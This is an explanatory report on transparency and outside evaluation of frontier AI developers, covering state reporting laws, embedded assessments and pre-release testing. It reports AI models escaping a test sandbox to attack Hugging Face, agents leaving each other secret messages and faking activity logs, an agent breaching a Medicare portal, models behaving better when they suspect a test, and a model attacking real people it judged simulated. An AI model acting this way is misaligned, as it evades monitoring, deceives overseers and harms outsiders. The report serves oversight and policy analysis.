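Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They do not need the state's approval, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. This retention rule covers only redacted information, so it does not require a developer to keep a test transcript that never appeared in a draft of the document.

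New York's law is very similar. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The summaries on internal use go to a new office in the state's financial regulator, and the law exempts them from disclosure too. But the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets that office consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information after incidents. Researchers could ask the office to require fuller test reports, which it could do without a new law.

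Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking the reporting rules in these three state laws. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. A researcher who suspects that a company has left out a bad result can complain, but cannot use these laws to make it produce the data.

Outsiders can still compare what a company promised with what it published. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has done this twice with OpenAI. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's September claim that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments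 it had committed to, including on loss of control. Both are allegations, not court findings. The group could make these comparisons because the framework is public, but this method cannot show whether a published test result is correct.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November the state sued the company, alleging that its safety claims were deceptive (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). The state's lawyers may therefore obtain records that the public summaries leave out, but researchers would not gain access to them, as with the ChatGPT logs in the copyright cases.

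### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid copying or restrict note-taking.

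The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The auditor must also have experience with people who understand frontier model safety, so there may be few candidates.

The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including whether it followed its own framework. The auditor does not have to repeat any test or judge whether the model is safe. A company that commits to a weak test in its framework and runs it properly could therefore pass.

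Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Even the state's emergency agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted copy. Any unredacted version they obtain is exempt from public records requests, as are the auditor's notes and working papers. Researchers will be able to read about the auditor's method and the kind of information reviewed, but cannot demand the information itself.

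The Illinois law makes it slightly easier for companies to give researchers early access, though they can still refuse. A company that gives a model to outsiders mainly for research has not "deployed" it under the law, so it does not have to publish a release report first.

### What replicating a test result requires

Suppose an academic wants to check a result Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2, its November 2026 model. Anthropic deliberately weakened a test sandbox and counted how often the model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model did so in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

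A percentage like this, with a short description of the test, would probably be enough for a summary under SB 53. The academic would need the sandbox and at least five kinds of record to replicate the test.

| Record | How it could change the 3.1% |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Instructions may forbid outside files clearly, vaguely or not at all |
| Outputs | Full transcripts may show that the model misunderstood a rule rather than ignored it |
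| Model version | The company may have tested an earlier version, or one with different safeguards |
| Scaffolding (the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts) | An extra tool may offer another way out of the sandbox |
| Grading | A person or another model must decide what counts as using an outside file |

The percentages alone do not show whether Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Opus 5.5. If Anthropic had used 1,000 independent scenarios for each model, the difference would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, far more than the reported gap of 0.2. Anthropic would need roughly 60,000 scenarios per model to reduce the margin to 0.2. The improvement over Mythos 5 is much more convincing, because a fall from 39% to 3.1% would be clear with only 100 scenarios per model.

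Grading errors could matter as much as chance. If the grader missed a third of Mythos 5.2's violations, its true rate would be about 4.7%, and if the grader also caught all of Opus 5.5's violations, the ranking of the two models would reverse.

With the transcripts, researchers could check the grading without running the model again. In a test of 1,000 scenarios with 31 reported violations, they could read those 31 transcripts and a random 300 of the others. If they found no violations among the 300, they could be 95% confident that the grader had missed violations in fewer than about 1% of the transcripts it marked as clean. That could still mean up to about ten missed violations, so they might want to read more.

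Developers seem to publish even less about their methods than outside evaluators do. Reuel and colleagues found that, for results reported by both, outside evaluators had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings, such as the prompt format and the amount of randomness in the model's answers, while developers had supplied none. The study relies largely on standardised databases, so it may miss settings that a developer gave elsewhere.

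Illinois's requirement that summaries be machine-readable should make developers' claims easier to collect and compare. But the format won't help researchers recover a prompt or grading rule that a summary leaves out.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's threshold

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI internally tested its models' hacking ability with the usual safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their sandbox to outside software libraries. They reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, apparently to get the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

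SB 53 was already in force, but it covers only two groups of "critical safety incidents". The first involves actual harm, either from a catastrophe or through death or injury after someone tampers with a model's weights or its developer loses control of it. The second involves a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

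An official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. That is surely right for the categories that require death, injury or catastrophe, since none has been reported, but it is less clear for deception. The law excludes only tests meant to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, although KQED says the exclusion applies.

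In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This strongly resembles deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. The state would still have to find that the behavior materially increased catastrophic risk, which is debatable. But the official spoke before the report came out, so its findings gave the state a good reason to reconsider.

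Even if the law had applied, researchers would have learned little from it. An incident report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. The report goes to the state in confidence, so outsiders can't easily tell whether companies obey the rule. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53.

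Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

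### OpenAI's late disclosures

The Hugging Face attack became public within weeks, but other cases took much longer. Most of the 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October dated from May or June. In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

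| Law | In force in June 2026? | Would it have covered the Medicare breach? | Deadline for a covered incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, but the Commission could not yet enforce it | Doubtful, because the effects were minor and outside the EU | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 to 15 days for other harms |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Probably not, unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk | 15 days |
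| New York, RAISE Act | No | Same definition as California | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Same definition as California | 72 hours |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the company must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Nothing suggests that the Medicare breach posed such a risk.

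These deadlines run from when the company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe that one has occurred. The Australian government learned of the breach at least nine weeks after it happened, which is far longer than any of the deadlines. If OpenAI noticed the breach in June, it would have missed a 15-day deadline by more than six weeks, but it might have met one if it noticed only in late August. Late discovery is a realistic possibility, since OpenAI had been slow to notice other cases from June.

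A shorter deadline can't speed up the reporting of an incident that nobody has noticed. Better monitoring would help more. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when a company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

None of the state laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. California may share incident reports with its legislature and governor, state agencies and the federal government. New York's office may, but need not, share them with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones.

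Researchers have so far learned more about individual failures from OpenAI's voluntary page than they are likely to learn through these laws, because the page describes each case and the states will give them only totals. However, OpenAI decides what to put on the page and when. Researchers can't use it to calculate how often agents misbehave, because they don't know how many cases OpenAI missed or left out, or how many tasks its agents carried out. KQED notes that other developers' silence does not mean they had no similar incidents. A company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that does neither.

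### Redacting dangerous test details

Security is a strong reason to keep some test records private. If a test measures whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, its prompts and the model's best answers could serve as instructions. A report on a hacking test may describe an unpatched software flaw. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models.

Redactions make it hard to tell a careful test from a poor one. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed 190 of 200 questions about biological weapons, but redacts the questions. This result would be reassuring if experts had found the questions realistic and the model had several attempts with good tools. It would mean much less if the model had one attempt and refused most questions because its safety filters were on, since an attacker might bypass them.

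A developer could publish much of the missing information safely. The number of questions and attempts, the model version, the general type of tools and how often two graders agreed would help an attacker very little. Human experts' scores on the same questions would also help readers judge the model's result. These details would expose many weak tests, but they would not allow an exact replication. Security is no reason to hide the model's answers on harmless subjects such as mathematics, though a developer may still want to keep some questions secret for future tests.

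Trade secrets are a weaker reason for redaction. A developer may have put a lot of work into its scaffolding, and a competitor could benefit from the details. That could justify withholding the code, but not the fact that the model failed a test. State laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets only where "necessary", and the developer is the first to judge what is necessary.

Charnock and colleagues propose that when outside evaluators work inside a company, the developer should have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would control the rest of the report and state whether any redaction matters to its conclusions, so readers would know if a missing passage could change the result. METR's redacted reports raise the same issue. The Illinois auditor will see unredacted versions of what a company publishes, but the law does not require the auditor to tell readers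 whether the redactions are misleading.

For the most dangerous tests, a second team could regrade the original transcripts in a secure room and publish only its scores and how often it disagreed with the company. This would reveal grading errors without releasing instructions for a weapon. It would add some risk because more people would see the material, and the team would need both security clearance and expertise. The EU code and the state laws allow companies to arrange such a check, but none gives independent researchers the right to request one.

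## Evaluators working inside the companies

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, outsiders other than regulators and litigants can see a developer's unpublished test records only if the developer agrees. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made such agreements with a handful of evaluation groups, which carry out embedded assessments, usually in the company's own offices. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group GovAI, think such evaluators should have about as much access as employees who assess similar risks. OpenAI's agreements give them considerably less.

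### METR's assessments from February to August

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models, carried out the first embedded assessment in March. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the AI agents Anthropic uses in-house. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available for questions. The METR staff member found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic soon fixed. None of them seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

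METR, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, called one of the flaws "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send prompts to the model would almost certainly have missed it. But one person examined a subset of the systems for three weeks, so the lack of a worse finding is weak evidence about the rest.

METR also tried a broader and shallower method for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Four companies each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved what non-public information it could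 disclose.

METR designed this exercise to assess companies rather than single models, and to be repeated at intervals rather than tied to releases. The regular schedule is useful because a company can use a model in-house for months before the public sees it. However, the companies supplied the information about their monitoring. METR could test the models itself, but had less opportunity to check what the companies said about their internal practices. It drew some direct evidence from the March exercise, which covered only Anthropic.

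For the third assessment, OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at the company in July and August. Charnock and colleagues describe serious limits on this work. The evaluators could read what the agents had done, but they could not query the model involved to test whether it would do the same again in a similar situation. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had to ask OpenAI how it had compiled the datasets they were reading, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts because theirs were limited.

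The evaluators also had far too much to read, since the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. One person reading eight hours a day for the six days would have had about ten seconds for each. The evaluators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Even so, the public learned about the attacking agents' secret messages and faked logs from the evaluators' report.

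METR published a post on 28 July about the access such investigations might require. Charnock and colleagues give a similar list, which includes transcripts, intermediate versions of the model, the environment in which the agents ran and enough computing power. Companies could agree to all of this before anything goes wrong. An evaluator who already has a contract and knows the systems can start much sooner than one who has to negotiate during a crisis.

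### The September pledges and the White House Accord

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators as an ongoing arrangement. He argued that outsiders need them to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no comparable commitment.

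*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the principles OpenAI published for this work ten days after Altman's pledge. The company wants assessors to examine its "safety cases", structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. They would check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff met the conditions that a safety case sets. Developers would get time to fix problems before evaluators publish, and could request redactions. Safety cases are a sensible subject for an assessment, but an evaluator who starts from the company's own claims may overlook a risk that none of them mentions.

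Evaluators cannot enforce a chief executive's public promise, and OpenAI soon described its obligations differently. When it announced its first agreements in November, it presented them as fulfilling commitments under a "White House Accord" and did not mention Altman's pledge, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the accord but fears that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger promise.

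It is unclear what the accord requires or whether it legally binds any company. Mowshowitz also writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit evaluators, which suggests the accord is voluntary, at least on this point. Researchers should not count on it to give them any rights.

### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues' paper is the most detailed attempt so far to describe what an embedded assessment should look like. It focuses on the risks of AI that developers use in-house and lists seven questions for the company and the evaluator to settle before they begin.

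| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; restrictions on those agents; whether models behave as intended | All three, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, on a par with comparable employees; the company gives reasons for any refusal |
| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
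| When does it happen? | When the company chooses, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous work, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What do evaluators publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
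| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government | A senior employee, then the board; eventually a government body if all else fails |

The company would also publish a response that says which recommendations it accepts and how it plans to carry them out. Evaluators cannot make a company fix anything, but a public plan at least lets outsiders see whether it tried.

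Companies reasonably object that evaluators who sit in the office will overhear things and may later take a job with a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised workspaces, company-owned devices and cooling-off periods, and note that some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before they accept paid work from a bank they supervised. They also argue that working on site can be safer than remote access, since nobody has to send login details or sensitive files over the internet. This argument is persuasive for the theft of files, but less so for ideas that an evaluator remembers after leaving.

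The legal risk is harder to remove. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could presumably demand an evaluator's findings in the same way. A company that invites evaluators in therefore creates evidence that others may use against it. As long as assessments are voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing them, which puts the more open ones at a disadvantage.

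The paper suggests managing such risks partly through exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. This goes too far, because a company could complete the assessments that turned out well and cancel the rest. The evaluator would need at least the right to announce that the company had withdrawn.

### OpenAI's four pilots

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. The four have quite different tasks.

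Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers. It has argued that evaluators need to see a model's development because tests of the finished version come too late for incidents like the Hugging Face attack. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months examining whether training rewards such covert behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI, so it knows the company's methods well but also has an interest in preserving the relationship.

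METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample intermediate versions of the model and read transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

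Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion. This kind of help may well make models safer, but the public should not treat it as an independent check.

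Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any evaluator's terms. Transluce, a nonprofit, will review the tests OpenAI uses internally to detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. The table compares its terms with Apollo's and those of METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the staffing and payment for METR's assessment.

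| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Staff | Equal to about two and a half full-time people | Six people | A team that OpenAI reviews and approves |
| Records | About 15 staff interviews; internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use; private version of a risk report | For the first stage, selected models and intermediate versions, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests; many transcripts; safety case documents |
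| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence | Two reports, including questions Apollo could not assess | Results on released models only, plus which requests for access OpenAI declined |

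Apollo's redaction clause is the best of the three for readers because it rules out the most obvious abuse. The term "non-public information" covers nearly everything an evaluator goes inside a company to see. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and may say whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, so readers should at least know when something important is missing.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction, because outsiders can't test those models themselves. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests catch deception in a released model but miss it in a newer one that only staff can use. Transluce could publish only the first finding. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full findings and could act on them, but the public would not see them.

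Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. It can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to agree, so the promise to publish a record of refusals is valuable. Readers would judge the report differently if OpenAI had refused eight requests out of ten than if it had refused one, and other evaluators could use the record to decide what to ask for in their own contracts. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment after the pilot, in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

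Apollo was already in dispute with OpenAI by early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while the two sides were still talking.

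Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI planned to start narrowly and widen the access later. But with access to part of one model's training, Apollo could not learn what models do during internal use, which is one of the four matters it announced it would examine. The safety nonprofit Nightingale similarly wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's remit. The talks were continuing on 5 December.

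Apollo insisted on a contractual right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". The dispute shows the value of this right, because without it the public might have learned of the narrower scope only from a line in the final report.

### Conversations with staff

Evaluators can't always tell from the records which ones matter, so they also need to talk to the people who made them. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). By her reading, only two of the four groups at OpenAI may talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

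Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

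This rule has a fair reason, since an employee may be mistaken or guessing about another team's work. But an employee with a complaint is unlikely to raise it if the company must join the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Employees also had a recent reason to be careful. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

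They deny this. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her concerned her access to an executive's email. She said she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face attack, and later said they were not about raising safety concerns.

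OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies while the investigation was under way. If so, an employee could have broken a rule that was unclear or did not exist when the work began. That would not excuse every disclosure, but it is a good argument for settling the rules before an assessment starts, as the GovAI paper recommends.

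The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside groups, and not to use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or narrow auditors' access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, and its November terms include rules on conversations with staff. Those rules are clearer than what Korbak describes, but also restrictive. There is no evidence that the dismissals caused the restrictions, but the dismissals may well make employees less willing to speak even where the rules allow it.

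### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic is the best test so far of how negotiated redaction affects a report. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty was large, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor close to 1.3 or 3.

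Readers can examine part of the evidence. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An outside statistician could examine these explanations.

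METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR responded by using its right to disclose the redactions. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

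Anthropic's reason is credible. A competitor would like to know which uses of AI speed up research the most, and anyone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast has a further reason not to spread such methods. But Anthropic could give the same reason for removing almost any good evidence on this subject. Although METR can confirm that the missing evidence mattered, readers can't judge whether Anthropic needed to remove all of it.

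The redactions are a greater loss because the evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Readers lose little by trusting an honest evaluator's summary of a clear measurement, but when experts could reasonably disagree about what the evidence means, readers lose the chance to hear from those who would have interpreted it differently.

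A companion report shows what private access can add despite these limits. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

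That figure is only 1.5% below two, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody who had read only the public report could have made this comparison. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have redacted any non-public information in the review, yet METR was able to publish a conclusion that was awkward for the company.

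AP (2026) reported METR's main finding on the day it appeared, and NPR noted that the finding had prompted calls for new rules on AI that builds better AI. Lawmakers may therefore act on a number without having seen the best evidence for it. To address this, Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the redacted material under the same terms and publish only whether it agreed with METR. Anthropic would have to trust a few more people, but competitors would learn nothing new.

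### University and social researchers

All the groups in these arrangements specialise in AI safety or in the inner workings of models. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. None of the announced projects covers ChatGPT's effects on its users. A psychologist who studies teenagers' conversations about self-harm needs usage logs and perhaps a survey, which an evaluator who reads training transcripts will not see.

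Transluce lists child safety and manipulation among its research interests, so a lack of suitable evaluators does not explain the gap. Developers and safety groups have prioritized loss of control over AI, which is understandable after the summer's incidents. But harm to ordinary users is already happening on some scale, and outside researchers still cannot measure it.

The form of the assessments also makes it hard for academics to take part. A lecturer can't easily leave a university for four months to work in a San Francisco office. METR and Transluce took no payment from the companies, which protects their independence but means somebody else must pay their staff. University researchers would also have to accept redactions and could rarely share their evidence with reviewers or with colleagues who want to repeat the analysis.

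The companies also choose their assessors, an arrangement that Harrington and Vermeulen criticised in 2024. This probably matters less here than it did for free credits, because METR and Apollo have both shown that they will publish unwelcome statements. But a qualified team that the company does not know or like still has no way to get access. An independent body could select some of the evaluators, or a company could reserve places for university researchers with their own questions.

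Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to cover more subjects and, where necessary, to involve several organisations with different expertise. Transluce says that it will support efforts to widen access for other researchers, and that embedded work cannot replace other forms of public transparency and oversight. For now, social scientists who want to study users have a better chance of getting access through arrangements such as Anthropic's usage-data pilot and, from January 2027, the Digital Services Act, which does not depend on an invitation from OpenAI.

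## Before or after release: what each stage can show

An evaluator who works inside OpenAI can study a model before release, when a bad finding can still stop or change the launch. A psychologist who requests ChatGPT data under the Digital Services Act studies the model after release. Researchers usually have to wait until the public is using a model to measure how often it fails, and by then the failures have already reached some users.

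### Testing before release

In testing, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. The company therefore decided against a general release and offered the model only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence, according to its *System Card* (2026). If Anthropic had released the model before testing it, attackers could have used it in the meantime. Testing before release matters even more for models with open weights, because a developer can't recall them.

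There is little time for such tests before release. Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the restricted release on 7 April. Some tests for biological weapons risk relied on human experts and took longer than automated ones, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of the model. It used the automated tests to check that the two versions had comparable abilities. Researchers can't use that shortcut to study effects that build up slowly. A study of whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier might take a year, and a university's ethics review alone could take all six weeks.

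Before release, developers also have no logs of the public using the new model. Logs from older models can partly fill this gap. For example, one of Anthropic's tests for destructive behaviour drew on transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. Outside testers could do the same if companies shared a sample of transcripts with them. But people may use a better model differently. Anthropic's staff came to trust Mythos Preview more than earlier models, so they often gave it more freedom and checked on it less.

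### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

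Suppose researchers see no failures in 1,000 test runs. Normally, they could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the runs and always behaved well when it did, only the other 40 would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. At the same confidence level, its failure rate in those situations could be as high as about 7%. This is a worst case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may still behave as it otherwise would.

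Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of being tested affects what its models do. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit. The investigator found evidence linking this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size of the effect, or of whether it made the model behave better or worse.

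In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. This is sensible, since a model that wrongly dismisses people as simulated would be dangerous outside a test too.

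The 25 experts interviewed for AISI's May 2026 report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence.

Researchers would need more than a score to investigate the problem themselves. With full transcripts, they could compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. But a model may recognise a test without writing this down. A Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. Researchers may therefore also need access to a model's internal activity. They could also study records of real work, in which a model has less reason to suspect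 a test.

### Harm during internal use

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm while the model is still inside the company. Before release, thieves could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue aims that its developer did not intend. METR pointed out that society requires strong security for research on dangerous pathogens long before there is a product to sell.

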